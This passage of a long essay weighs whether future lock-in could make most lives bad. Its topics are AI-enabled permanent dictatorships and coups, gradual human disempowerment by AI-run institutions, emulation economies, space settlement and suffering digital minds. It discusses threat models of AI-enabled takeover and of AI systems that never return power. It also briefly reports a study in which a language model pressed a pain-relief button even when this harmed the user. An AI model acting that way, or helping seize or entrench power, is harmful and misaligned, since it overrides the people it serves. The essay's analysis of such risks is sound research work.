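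Human and AI rivals are a bigger threat. The argument assumes a power with uncontested military and economic dominance and as many loyal AI systems as it wants. Such a power doesn't need human soldiers, police or workers, so they can't bring it down by refusing to work or by joining a rebellion. They would have to attack it, and it could watch for that.

In the extreme case, the ruling power could assign one human-level AI to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimated that renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. Watching 8.2 billion people would then cost roughly $720 trillion a year, several times world economic output. But the price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. A hundredfold drop would cut the cost to about $7 trillion a year, which a much richer world could easily afford. Prices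 may not keep falling this fast, because current chips are approaching physical limits.

According to the paper, so much surveillance would probably not be necessary. A dominant power might only need to stop people from building extremely destructive weapons and from leaving for unclaimed parts of space. It might also have to suppress certain ideas if some of its AI systems were stable only if nobody exposed them to the wrong argument. The paper's main uncertainty is cybersecurity, since a single hack might do more damage in a very centralised world than in a divided one.

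A power would also eventually run out of usable energy, and it might meet aliens. Finnveden and colleagues think first contact is probably billions of years away, even on assumptions that favour it, while Hanson estimates that it is roughly a billion years away. The outcome would depend on whether territory in space is easier to defend than to attack. After about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe should put each small cluster of galaxies out of reach of all the others, and any power that controls a whole cluster by then would never face an outsider again.

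Such limits are one reason the authors are less confident about trillions of years than about millions. If aliens overthrow a bad regime after a billion years and good lives fill the trillion years that follow, the regime doesn't determine whether history contains more bad lives than good.

### How anyone could get that far ahead

All of this assumes a power that already dominates the world, and no such power exists. Holden Karnofsky, in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), reviews why dictators have failed to stop their societies from changing and concludes that technology could probably remove most of the obstacles they faced. The exception is competition between societies, because governments with advanced technology could still attack or threaten each other, which might keep the world changing indefinitely. He calls his treatment of lock-in one of the least developed parts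 of his work and says he is far from confident in it.

MacAskill gives some reasons why the competition might end. The first country to automate science could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead over its rivals within months. The great powers might instead divide the galaxy by treaty. Or settlements in space might be so easy to defend that nobody tries to take them. If so, he notes, whoever claims a star system first could keep it forever, and a bad ruler could hold part of the galaxy without conquering the rest.

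MacAskill is more confident than Karnofsky that one country or alliance will pull ahead. AI that improves AI could make abilities grow faster and faster, so that a small lead quickly becomes decisive. Hanson has long doubted that any single project could outpace the whole world, and complains that MacAskill's 2022 book offers no other scenario that clearly leads to a takeover. MacAskill's newer argument partly answers him, because it involves a leading country or alliance rather than a lone AI outgrowing everyone. But it still assumes that others can't copy or steal the leader's advances quickly enough to keep up.

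A small group could also take over a country from within. *AI-Enabled Coups*, another Forethought paper, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes how such a group could use AI to seize power. Anyone who wants to rule by force today needs the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. If AI systems do that work and obey one person, that person no longer needs their cooperation. A coup in one country wouldn't by itself create a world government, but the group could go on to form one if that country had the decisive lead.

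### Rulers who don't die, subjects who don't object

MacAskill's 2025 essay adds several ways for values to last that are simpler than a supervised hierarchy of AIs. The simplest is for the rulers to stay alive. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to closely imitate him, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

The copies might not get along. Finnveden and colleagues note that people's goals are partly about themselves, so each copy of a person may want its own happiness, and each copy of Stalin might want to be the one in charge. Human minds also change a good deal as they learn and age. A dictator would probably do better with purpose-built AIs than with copies of his own brain.

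Sandberg's four-year estimate removes ageing but leaves today's rivals, armies and foreign governments in place, so it doesn't show that undying rulers are nothing to worry about. In a world where AI has already dealt with those threats to a ruler, old age could be the last thing that reliably ends a dictatorship, and a cure for it would then matter enormously.

A ruler can also shape the next generation. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AIs, whose preferences their makers will choose, and with enough technology parents might choose their children's preferences too. A dictatorship that designed its subjects could make them sincerely approve of it, so it wouldn't need the informers and prisons people associate with dictatorships. A democracy could also design its children to share the moral views of the day, and lose whatever progress comes from new generations seeing things afresh.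 Minds that approve of a regime could still suffer under it.

People might also make their own beliefs permanent. A religious zealot could choose to make his faith immune to any evidence, and a party member could do the same to prove her loyalty. MacAskill suspects that the pressure to do this wouldn't be limited to extremists, because any community might expect its members to make themselves incapable of holding views it finds abhorrent. Some of these choices would leave people with no reason to reverse them, as when someone wants both to obey a certain teacher and to keep wanting to. Such choices would matter to the distant future mainly if the people who made them held power for a very long time.

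### Would anyone want it to last forever?

Finnveden and colleagues concede that perhaps almost nobody would build an institution they couldn't later change. This would be a strong objection if the argument required someone to plan from the start to bind themselves for a million years.

It doesn't, because entrenchment can happen in stages. This is MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity" from the previous section, in which each period in power buys a longer one. The failure chance at each stage doesn't have to be zero, but it does have to keep falling. If it stays at 10%, the regime is certain to fail eventually. If it starts at 10% and halves at each stage, the chance of surviving every stage, however many there are, is about

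$$(1-0.1)(1-0.05)(1-0.025)\cdots \approx 81\%.$$

At each stage, the rulers only have to want to keep power for a while longer, which rulers usually do. MacAskill points out in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025) that a regime's laws and values can also be locked in gradually. A group might first secure its position and only later fix particular laws or values, without ever having had a grand plan. The point of no return might therefore come well before the technology for permanent rule exists.

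People also have ordinary reasons to take the early steps. If AI speeds up technology and politics, leaders may need much stronger institutions just to stay safe during their own lives. Finnveden and colleagues observe that once a society has set up central enforcement and constant checks on its AI systems, making them last another thousand years may take very little extra effort. Longer lives would also give selfish people a reason to care about the distant future, because they would expect to live in it.

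Fear of losing to someone worse may be an even stronger motive. MacAskill asks whether a liberal democracy would want to risk a fascist takeover in some future century, and whether fascists would want to risk the reverse. People have often tried to end such contests for good, and some have succeeded. In 1209, Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 Catharism had disappeared from Europe.

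Karnofsky adds that a society that prefers to stay open has to keep choosing openness, while one that chooses permanence may have to choose it only once. The drifting world in the previous section has the same asymmetry, which doesn't favour bad states over good ones.

The weakest step in the argument is from a leading country to a power that nobody can challenge, because it depends on how fast AI progresses and how well secrets are kept. If some power does get that far, the case that it could last for millions of years is fairly strong. The case for billions of years depends on AI systems having no unknown fault that would ever matter, which nobody can test.

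### Safeguards, and how they can fail

Caplan recommends avoiding world government. He calls succession the key to a totalitarian regime's longevity and argues that, as long as free states exist, totalitarian ones must either expose their future leaders to demoralising outside influences or fall behind. He warns on Econlib that exaggerated fears of other catastrophes could persuade people to unite the world and so create the conditions for permanent tyranny. Keeping the world divided has its own dangers, including war and uncontrolled competition.

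Hanson quotes MacAskill's 2022 book as favouring rules that stop any single country from becoming too populous, much as competition law stops firms from dominating a market. MacAskill has also suggested work on space governance and collective decision-making, where early rules might prevent the first settlers from keeping everything.

Another approach is to make commitments that expire. MacAskill suggests that the country leading in AI could pause its most advanced development for one month. Its leaders could then decide, with the latest information and better AI advice, whether to extend the pause. A one-month pause seems achievable, unlike one lasting decades, and each extension would need a new decision. Once human-level AI exists and does what its makers intend, that country could invite all the others to a one-month convention to write a constitution. The delegates might agree on one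 that lasts a year and then renegotiate it.

He hopes that such steps would lead to "viatopia", his word in a Forethought essay for a society that is well placed to reach something close to the best possible future. Viatopia is an intermediate stage, and people could reach it without knowing what that future would look like. It resembles the "long reflection" that he and Ord have discussed, a period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and can spend centuries, if necessary, working out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible.

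This relies on escape velocity too, but Jacob Watts, commenting on MacAskill's post, doubted that it would work the same way. A government that wants power always has a motive to use each stage to secure the next, but people who are reflecting may change their minds about continuing, so one month of reflection isn't guaranteed to lead to another. Watts also pointed out that conventions which bind the world for a month, then a year and then longer could themselves gradually lead to lock-in.

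Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that resists every change except those made through an approved process, such as a vote or moral reflection. A dominant power could make revolution impossible and still let the population change the system by voting. But this protects nobody if the institution also designs the voters, because it could create a generation that can't bring itself to vote for reform. Any such arrangement would have to protect the vote and limit what makers can do to the minds they create.

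Hanson objects to the long reflection because a power strong enough to hold back competition for centuries is strong enough to impose its own values, and MacAskill doesn't consider that risk in proposing the idea. Hanson also doubts that expert deliberation has ever changed values much. MacAskill does acknowledge a "lock-in paradox", in that we have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Finnveden and colleagues likewise think some stability may be necessary to rule out bad values permanently.

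The hypothetical drifting world from the previous section helps show when such protection is worth having. In that world, the yearly chances were 0.02% for a permanent bad state, 0.06% for a permanent good one and 0.02% for extinction, and the bad state came first 20% of the time. A temporary pause that cuts all three chances by the same proportion doesn't change that 20%, because it depends only on the ratios between them. A pause helps only if people use it to improve the odds. If they double the yearly chance of the good state from then on, the bad state comes first 12.5% of the time.

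Now suppose a permanent guardian prevents anyone else from setting up a bad state, but has some chance each year of becoming a tyrant itself. If that chance is 0.01%, the bad state comes first about 11% of the time. If it is 0.03%, the bad state comes first 27% of the time, and the world would have been safer without a guardian. A guardian that blocks every permanent settlement, including good ones, does worse still. Even if its chance of becoming a tyrant is only 0.01% a year, the only other way for the world to settle is extinction, at 0.02% a year, so the world ends in tyranny a third of the time.

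## Lock-in that nobody controls

A bad condition can last without a ruler. Everyone might want to end it, but nobody can, or anyone who tries alone is left worse off. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes a future in which evolution slowly erodes humanity's potential or its core values. He noted that this could take a long time, but that choices made much earlier might decide whether it happens.

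### Population growth and subsistence

The oldest account of such a trap is by the English economist Thomas Malthus, who wrote in 1798 that population tends to grow until income falls to subsistence, the level at which births only just replace deaths. Suppose a valley yields 1,000 sacks of grain a year however many people farm it, and each person needs one sack a year. With 100 people, each gets ten sacks. If the population grows by 2% a year while there is grain to spare, it reaches 1,000 after about 116 years, and each person gets one sack. A better plough then doubles the harvest and everyone has two sacks, but 35 years later there are 2,000 people with one sack each. A family that has fewer children doesn't escape, because its neighbours' children still crowd the valley.

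Most of the world has avoided this for two centuries because output has grown faster than population. If output grows by a fraction $g$ each year and population by a larger fraction $n$, income per person falls from $y$ to the subsistence level $s$ after

$$t = \frac{\ln(y/s)}{\ln\left(\frac{1+n}{1+g}\right)} \text{ years.}$$

Low birth rates may not protect us forever. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) calls Europe's declining population a temporary aberration, because people who want large families will leave more descendants who want them too. If 1% of a population grows by 2% a year and the rest stays constant, that 1% becomes half the population in about 232 years. This calculation assumes that children keep their parents' values, and many don't. Hanson also thinks the process is slow enough that economic growth can outpace it for now.

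### An economy of copied minds

Hanson is mainly concerned with what happens when minds can multiply as fast as factories can build computers. He imagines that engineers learn to emulate human brains before they can write human-level AI from scratch. A copy of an emulated lawyer already knows the law, so nobody has to raise or train it. It can take out a loan to buy its own computer and repay it from its wages.

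Suppose one lawyer is willing to copy herself whenever the copy could earn enough for its life to be worth living. She keeps making copies until wages fall to that level. Even if most other lawyers refuse to copy themselves, wages in the profession drop to near the lowest wage that any lawyer willing to do so will accept, and a large fraction of all lawyers are copies of her. If income starts at 50 times subsistence, and the population of minds doubles every year while output grows by 35% a year, everyone would be at subsistence in about ten years.

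Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for a job would fall to the cost of the computer hardware, plus a share of the training cost, plus whatever it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. The training share could be tiny, since a $1 million course adds only $1 per worker if a million copies share it. He agreed that minimum-wage laws could raise pay. But computer work can move easily, so a law in one country might mainly send the work elsewhere.

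In *The Age of Em*, Hanson's later book about this economy, most emulations ("ems") live in virtual reality, work most of the time, and are temporary copies that exist only to finish a short task. Ordinary humans live comfortably on the margins. Counting good and bad lives would be misleading because so many of the lives are short. Suppose an em lives 50 good years and, on 250 days of each year, makes a copy that lives for one day of drudgery. That makes one good life and 12,500 bad ones, but the bad lives total only about 34 years, so the welfare sum is positive if good and bad days are equally intense.

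Hanson gives several reasons to think that such lives could be good. People make copies only if they expect the copies' lives to be worth living. Over time, selection also favours minds that value life even when it is hard or short. In a 2016 review of the book on Econlib, Bryan Caplan quotes Hanson's point that subsistence wages have been the norm through most of history and that poor ems need not suffer hunger, pain or sickness. Caplan objects that employers would mostly copy humble workaholics who are content to serve, so the ems would be much less like typical humans than Hanson assumes. If Caplan is right, that is another reason to expect contented workers.

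The first reason holds only if the original really has a choice. Hanson himself warns that someone who steals a copy could torture millions of illicit copies into working as slaves. The second reason shows that the ems would want to live, not that they would be happy.

Our World in Data's *What do poor people think about poverty?* (2017) uses survey data to argue that people who live on very little don't share the romantic view of poverty. But hunger and illness are a large part of what makes human poverty bad, and ems could avoid both, so the survey data is weak evidence that poverty would be bad for ems.

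I worry more about how little margin for error the mechanism leaves. Copying stops when the copier judges that one more life would be barely worth living. If she is slightly too optimistic, or if we set the neutral point slightly higher than she does, most lives in the economy could be bad rather than good.

### Selection against what we value

Changes in the minds themselves might be a bigger problem than low wages. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom describes two ways competition could remove traits we value while technology keeps advancing. In one, uploaded people find it profitable to replace parts of their own minds with standard modules that do the job better, until no conscious mind remains. In the other, the minds stay conscious, but those that do nothing but work outcompete those that spend time on play, humour, love and art.

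A world of unconscious machines would add nothing to the all-time total, however sad we might find the loss, while a world of joyless workers could make the total negative, but only if their work feels bad. Minds shaped by selection for work might enjoy it or feel very little.

Even small disadvantages matter over long periods. Suppose half of all minds have a trait, such as a need for leisure, that makes their numbers grow 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly than the rest. If $c$ is this difference in growth rates, the ratio of minds with the trait to minds without it after $t$ years is $e^{-ct}$. After 1,000 years, 27% of minds still have the trait. After 10,000 years, only about one in 22,000 does.

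Evolution produced humour, art and love, so they must once have been useful, or at least not too harmful. Bostrom discusses the possibility that some of them survive because they are displays that take a lot of effort and are hard to fake. Telling a good story, for example, shows intelligence. But software minds might be able to prove their abilities by letting others inspect their code, and storytelling would then use up resources without giving them any advantage.

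Bostrom argues that if the most competitive minds are not ones we value, only a singleton could reliably prevent them from taking over. It could tax minds designed purely for output and subsidise the others, which would change which minds have an evolutionary advantage. In the example above, a transfer that offset the 0.1% disadvantage would be enough. A single country that tried this would lose ground to countries that didn't, and the policy would also have to cover settlers in space.

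However, the transfers have to continue for as long as the competition would otherwise resume, so the institution enforcing them would need to be about as durable as the regimes in the previous section and have the power to stop anyone from opting out. Such a singleton would replace one kind of lock-in with another. That looks good if unrestrained competition would almost certainly fill the future with misery and the singleton is unlikely to become cruel. It looks much worse if competition would lead to a drab or unconscious world, because total welfare near zero is far better than what a sadistic singleton could produce.

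### Races that nobody can leave

Competition can wear away values even when nobody reproduces. In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes a lake with 1,000 fish farms. Each would earn $1,000 a month, but each farm's waste costs every farm $1 a month, so nobody makes a profit. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the farmers install one, each earns $700. But a farmer who then switches his filter off earns $999, while the others drop to $699. Others copy him to keep up, until nobody makes a profit.

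In races like this, anyone who keeps a value that makes them less competitive falls behind someone who gives it up. Alexander lists four things that have kept such races from destroying everything people care about: spare resources, physical limits on what anyone can do to others, the need to please workers, customers and voters, and agreements to hold back. One physical limit, for instance, is that slave owners have to let people eat and sleep to get any work out of them. He fears that new technology will weaken most of these four restraints, and like Bostrom he looks to a single benevolent power strong enough to end the competition.

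### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) examines what would happen if institutions no longer needed people. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people. About 60% of US economic output pays for labour and about 70% is consumer spending, so most of the economy consists of people producing things for other people. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In "rentier states", which live off oil or similar income instead of taxes, people take less part in politics and rulers can buy the loyalty of elites and the army.

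If AI does nearly all work better and more cheaply, every country could come to resemble a rentier state. Workers could no longer strike, police and soldiers could no longer refuse orders, and consumers would have less to spend. Culture would also lose a safeguard. Ideologies that ruin their communities have tended to disappear with them, but an ideology that AIs spread among themselves could persist no matter how many people it harmed.

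Each company hands over decisions to AI systems because its competitors do, and each country does the same for fear of its rivals, so control can be lost without any AI system rebelling. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) therefore classifies gradual loss of control as a risk with many agents and no single defining event.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why one institution may be unable to correct another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone a generous income. This solves the immediate economic problem, but people now depend on a government that doesn't depend on them, so they have little to bargain with if politicians later cut the payments. The companies can also use their wealth to influence the government and public opinion.

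In the milder outcome, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little say in where society is going. In the more severe one, absolute disempowerment, AI companies outbid people for land and energy, and many people can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in that position to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they don't understand or influence. They think human extinction is a plausible end point.

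Only some of these outcomes could make the all-time total negative. People who lose power but remain comfortable may still have good lives, and extinction would add no more human lives. If a population of ten billion lived in misery for a million years, with each life lasting a century, it would add $10^{14}$ bad lives, far more than all human lives so far. But an economy run by AI could contain many more digital minds than that. If those minds can feel, their lives would probably determine whether the total is positive or negative.

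Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks people would fight back long before this point. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that the feedback loops in Kulveit and colleagues' account only make things worse, as if society would not react to its own decline. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers have already gone on strike over AI. The people whose jobs are now at risk are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, so the world is unlikely to drift in one direction all at once.

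These are good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but weaker reasons to think people could reverse one. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. Resistance works best while employers and governments still need people, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance and automated forces to make later protest much harder. Differences between countries help only if the cautious ones can keep up. If the countries that hand the most over to AI become the most powerful, the others may have to follow or lose influence.

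Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the economy AI controls, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and building AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI to be stopgaps, because the more profit a limit costs, the more companies gain by evading it. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Why a race is unlikely to last forever

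Races often end because somebody wins, and the winner no longer needs to sacrifice everything to stay ahead. If the winner turns out to be a tyrant, the tyranny is what lasts rather than the race.

For a race to last a billion years, the competitors would have to be so evenly matched that nobody ever wins, yet in enough danger that anyone who slows down loses their place. These requirements are in tension. If defence is weak, one competitor can eventually conquer the rest. Strong defence lets a society hold its territory even while spending half its income on art, so most of the pressure to give up art disappears. Population growth within each territory could still push people to subsistence, but a society safe from its neighbours could limit its own growth.

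The competitors would also have to keep failing to reach an agreement. In the earlier billion-year example, with good and bad years equally intense, the total yearly chance of escape by any route has to be below about 1.6 in a billion. That seems very low for a world of intelligent beings who would nearly all gain from a truce. Countries today struggle to verify that their rivals are keeping their promises, but Forethought's essay on path-dependence argues that AGI could enforce treaties indefinitely if each side could inspect the other's AI systems and confirm their loyalty to the agreement. AGI could therefore end a race as well as keep a dictator in power.

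Gradual disempowerment could last longer than a race, because it can continue after the competition ends. But it needs an economy that can maintain itself without human labour, security forces that never side with the public, and AI systems that never give power back. If each AI still does what its owner asks, some owners can still change course, although a company or country that does so alone may fall behind. If competition between them ends, the winner can decide how to treat everyone else. I therefore think both races and gradual disempowerment are more likely to determine who ends up in control than to remain the final state of the world.

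### Settlements beyond recall

Distance could make some choices impossible to undo. A radio message travels only slightly faster than a ship moving at close to the speed of light. If a ship leaves at 99% of light speed and its owners change their minds a year later, their message catches up when the ship is 99 light years away. At 99.9% of light speed, it catches up after 999 light years. If the ship's destination is nearer than that, the ship arrives before the message reaches it.

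Catching up with the settlers doesn't help if they ignore the message. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines small probes that carry an AGI and tiny robots, build an industrial base on arrival, and then build radio telescopes to receive further instructions. He estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send probes to every star system in the galaxy and to every other galaxy within reach. The probes' designers might be able to steer the settlements for a long time, but people who later regretted the project might not.

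If star systems are easier to defend than to attack, each settlement can keep its own order indefinitely, so the first division of territory matters a great deal. A "finders keepers" rule would give nearly everything to the groups that are most powerful when settlement begins, while an auction would give it to the richest. Settlers who spend resources on anything except speed would arrive later and find fewer unclaimed stars, so the initial rush could favour single-minded expansion. That pressure would ease once all the stars had owners.

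The result would be a fixed mix of good and bad societies. Suppose each new society has a 20% chance of becoming permanently bad. If one society fills all of space, there is a 20% chance that nearly all future lives are bad. If 1,000 equally populous societies each face that chance independently, about 200 of them will be bad, and the chance that more than half are bad is practically zero. Total welfare is then almost certain to be positive, unless bad societies are more than about four times as bad as good ones are good.

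In this example, a patchwork therefore makes pan-generational net suffering less likely but an astronomical suffering outcome more likely. A single society has a 20% chance of being bad, but among 1,000 societies some almost certainly will be, and their neighbours may be unable to rescue anyone. The result also depends on the societies being independent. If all the settlers start with the same AI system or ideology, they could all go wrong in the same way, and the patchwork would be no safer than a single society.

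Defence might not keep its advantage. Castles and trenches protected people only until someone invented better ways to attack, though a civilisation that had already made every important discovery might not face such surprises. Owners could also trade star systems or give them away, and a bad society could change from within. A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that one actor could dominate space permanently, citing radiation and the difficulty of sending power and data across planetary distances. Those difficulties would also hamper anyone attempting a rescue.

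Waiting would keep more options open. *How to make the future better* suggests delaying widespread space settlement and the large-scale use of resources elsewhere in the solar system. Those resources alone could give a country perhaps a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, enough to outgrow its rivals without attacking them. But a delay only works if it binds everyone who can launch a probe, since one successful launch could start an expansion that nobody can stop. As with Bostrom's transfers, enforcing the delay would take something close to a singleton.

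### Nature without people

If humans died out and most other species survived, wild animals would go on being born and dying for as long as Earth remained habitable, with no need for a government or an economy. Whether this would make total welfare across history negative depends on whether most of their lives are bad, which nobody has established.

At the rate in the earlier estimate, another 500 million years would add $5 \times 10^{23}$ fish lives, slightly more than have been lived so far. If most of these lives are bad, human extinction would remove the only species that might have changed how wild animals live or created enough good lives elsewhere to compensate.

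Another species might eventually build a civilisation that could do the same, as MacAskill expects. If we take the chance as exactly 50% over 500 million years and assume it is the same every year, there would be no such civilisation for about 72% of that time on average. Even if no such species appeared, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. But neither would necessarily help wild animals. Humans have had a civilisation for thousands of years and have done very little for them.

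People could also spread nature to other worlds. In directed panspermia, a probe carries microbes to a lifeless planet in the hope that a biosphere will develop there over billions of years. The philosopher Gary O'Brien opposes this in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* (2022). He argues that since no human would live to benefit, only the value of the resulting world could justify it. If animals evolve there as they did here, most will probably die soon after birth, often painfully. He concludes that we have strong reasons to expect such a world to contain more bad than good.

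One objection is that most wild lives may not be bad, as Browning and Veit argue about animals on Earth. Another is that seeded planets might never get beyond microbes, which presumably feel nothing. On Earth, animals took around three billion years to appear. That possibility makes suffering on any given planet less likely, but it doesn't give a reason to seed the planet unless life has value even when nothing can feel. Some supporters of panspermia believe it does, including the chemist Michael Mautner, who defends a life-centred ethics on which spreading life is a human purpose in itself.

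A further objection is that intelligent beings might evolve, have good lives of their own, and improve the lives of other animals. Suppose animals evolve on ten of 1,000 seeded planets, and each of those ten adds −1 to the total. Suppose one of the ten also produces a civilisation worth +20. The total is then +10, but it would be −5 if the civilisation were worth only +5. We have no good estimate of any of these numbers.

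A later civilisation could visit a seeded planet and change conditions there, but only if one survives and knows where to look. If we are unsure whether seeding would do good, waiting seems much safer, because the planets will still be there in a thousand years and microbes that have spread across a planet would be extremely hard to remove.

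## What could make most of the locked-in lives bad

A dictatorship with immortal rulers, an economy that can run without people and a planet seeded with life could each last a billion years without much misery. For one of these futures to make the all-time total negative, something must also keep making lives bad. The main candidates are indifference, cruelty, conflict and error.

Any of these could cause an astronomical amount of suffering, but it is much harder for them to make bad lives the majority across history. Suppose a source of suffering operates while a share $d$ of all lives are lived, reaches a share $r$ of those lives, and makes a share $m$ of the lives it reaches bad. If every other life is good, bad lives are the majority when

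$$d\,r\,m > \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

If the three shares are equal, each has to be above 79% for most lives to be bad. A source that operates during 90% of all lives, reaches half of those, and ruins 90% of the lives it reaches makes only about 41% of all lives bad. If the suffering is intense, the welfare sum can turn negative with fewer bad lives. When a bad life is ten times as bad as a good one is good, the sum is negative if more than about 9% of lives are bad.

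### Workers that can suffer

An AI might cause suffering without wanting to, because minds that suffer are useful to it. Sotala and Gloor call such minds "suffering subroutines", a term from Brian Tomasik. Pain evolved as a way to guide behaviour, so it may be the simplest way to do that. A superintelligence that needs its workers to avoid damage might therefore build workers that feel pain. Empathy might not restrain it, because humans evolved to care about one another through mutual dependence, and an AI that rules alone would not depend on anyone.

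The claim that these workers would have hardly any joy is based on a theory that psychologist Barbara Fredrickson published in 1998. Fear gives people an urge to escape, anger an urge to attack, and disgust an urge to get rid of something. Joy makes people playful, and play can take almost any form. The benefits of joy come more slowly and are more personal, so an AI trying to stay in control might leave joy out of its workers.

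A worker without joy doesn't have to suffer much to have a bad life. If it feels nothing in particular 99% of the time and mild distress the other 1%, its life is bad by the balance of feeling. A person who is in pain for 10% of her life and happy for half of it suffers far more, yet her life may well be good. If the argument is right, nearly all the workers would have bad lives, but perhaps only slightly bad ones. History could then end in pan-generational net suffering without any of the severe suffering that defines an s-risk.

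The argument assumes that the workers need feelings. People pull a hand away from a hot stove before they feel the burn, so at least some protective behaviour works without pain. Evolution also had to build on existing nervous systems, whereas an engineer can design a worker from scratch.

Joy may also be more useful than the argument suggests. Sotala and Gloor accept that the AI would value knowledge that helps a worker do its job, and a worker that has to learn might need curiosity and play. But the AI could let one digital worker learn happily for a year and then run a million copies that only repeat what it learned.

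Even workers that need feelings might not need bad ones. The philosopher David Pearce argues that minds could run on "gradients of bliss", feeling wonderful when things go well and slightly less wonderful when they don't. Similarly, in reinforcement learning, a program learns from numerical rewards, and rewards of 0 for success and −10 for failure favour the same behaviour as rewards of 100 and 90, as long as the program can't change how long the task lasts. Nobody knows whether such numbers have anything to do with feelings. But the example suggests that a mind can learn from the difference between two outcomes even if both are pleasant, so an indifferent AI would have a reason to choose pain only if pain took fewer resources or were easier to build.

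The effect on the total depends on the AI's goals. An AI that gives feelings no weight could fill every star system with suffering workers, and bad lives would then be the majority. An AI that cares only about humans might keep them happy while its machines suffer, and two suffering machines for each happy human would be enough to make most lives bad. Sotala and Gloor also describe an AI that tries to create as much happiness as possible, as quickly as possible. Bostrom once estimated that each second of delay in settling space loses $10^{14}$ potential lives. If painless robots took a year longer to develop, waiting for them would lose about $3 \times 10^{21}$ lives, so the AI might send robots that suffer. Because it would do so only to create far more happy lives, the result could be astronomical suffering with a positive total.

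The number of suffering workers would also depend on how complex a mind must be to suffer. If very simple programs can suffer, a careless AI would create huge numbers of them by accident. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, as Metzinger has proposed, few programs might be able to suffer, and designers could leave the self-model out.

Pain-like patterns can appear in AI systems that nobody designed to have them. Nautilus' *Can AI “Feel” Pain?* describes a 2026 preprint led by Cameron Berg of the nonprofit Reciprocal Research. The researchers found internal patterns for pain, distinct from those for fear and sadness, in 25 language models. When they strengthened these patterns, the models wrote about discomfort and worthlessness. One model pressed a pain-relief button even when this harmed the user. Berg says the study doesn't settle whether the models feel anything, and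 a system trained on human writing could represent pain as a concept without feeling it.

Minds can also be conscious without suffering or enjoying anything, and even a trillion such minds would add nothing to the welfare sum. *Philosopher argues AI consciousness may remain unknowable* (Jenkins, 2026) reports the Cambridge philosopher Tom McClelland's view that a self-driving car might experience the road without minding where it goes. He thinks any conscious AI we create by accident probably won't be the kind we need to worry about.

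### Minds created for study

Bostrom used the term "mind crime" for harm that an AI does to minds inside its own computations. An AI might try to understand people by simulating them in enough detail for the simulations to be conscious, putting them through various situations, and deleting them afterwards. It might also simulate the evolution of life on Earth, perhaps to estimate how likely it is to meet other civilisations.

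A faithful simulation has the same balance of good and bad lives as the original. If an AI reruns human history 1,000 times, the human total becomes 1,001 times as large but keeps its sign. If it reruns the evolution of animals, the result depends on whether most wild animals have bad lives, which nobody has established. Simulations can change the sign only if they are worse than the original, as they would be if the AI ran them mainly to study terror or grief.

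Sotala and Gloor note that simulated minds could one day outnumber all others, so mind crime, the mistreatment of simulated minds, could reach most of the minds in history. It seems less likely to last, because an AI that has learned what a painful experiment can teach it has no scientific reason to repeat the experiment for a billion years. Mind crime could easily produce astronomical suffering, but bad lives would be the majority across history only if the experiments made up most of what the AI ever does with its computers.

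### Factory farming as a precedent

Factory farming is the clearest precedent for how indifference can make most lives bad. It involves huge numbers of animals that are useful, can feel and have no power. Farmers don't need to want the animals to suffer, because the suffering is a by-product of breeding and housing them for output. Each year's farmed animals, including fish, outnumber human births by more than 1,000 to one, so if most of them have bad lives, so do most of the beings that people bring into the world. Most of the people who benefit may still have good lives.

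People know that animals can feel, but they still slaughter them. Down To Earth's *Why AI consciousness could become the next great societal divide* observes that people generally agree that pigs feel pain but still disagree strongly about how to treat them. The number of land animals slaughtered each year has risen from about 68 billion in 2012 to more than 80 billion now.

But the parallel is imperfect. Chickens inherit needs from their wild ancestors that they can't meet in a crowded shed, and breeders can change those needs only slowly. The designer of a digital mind could choose its needs to suit its work. Digital minds could also complain in words, but their owners could easily dismiss the complaints, because AI systems learn from human writing and can talk convincingly about feelings whether or not they have any. Businesses and governments would have financial reasons to dismiss them,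 because protecting AI could limit how they train and use it.

Factory farming may also be temporary. The essayist Ben West argues that people are "not evil, just lazy", and that they would give it up if growing meat from cells became cheaper. They would presumably also stop using workers that suffer if painless ones cost no more. A practice that ends within a few centuries adds little to a billion-year total, unless people take it into space or an AI copies it.

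In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one participant put the chance of creating AI that can suffer at 0.0001%, but added that if we did, we might instantly cause many orders of magnitude more suffering than all factory farming ever has. Another called creating such AI absurdly unlikely. According to the survey, the experts seemed a little uncomfortable with the subject.

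### What experts expect of digital minds

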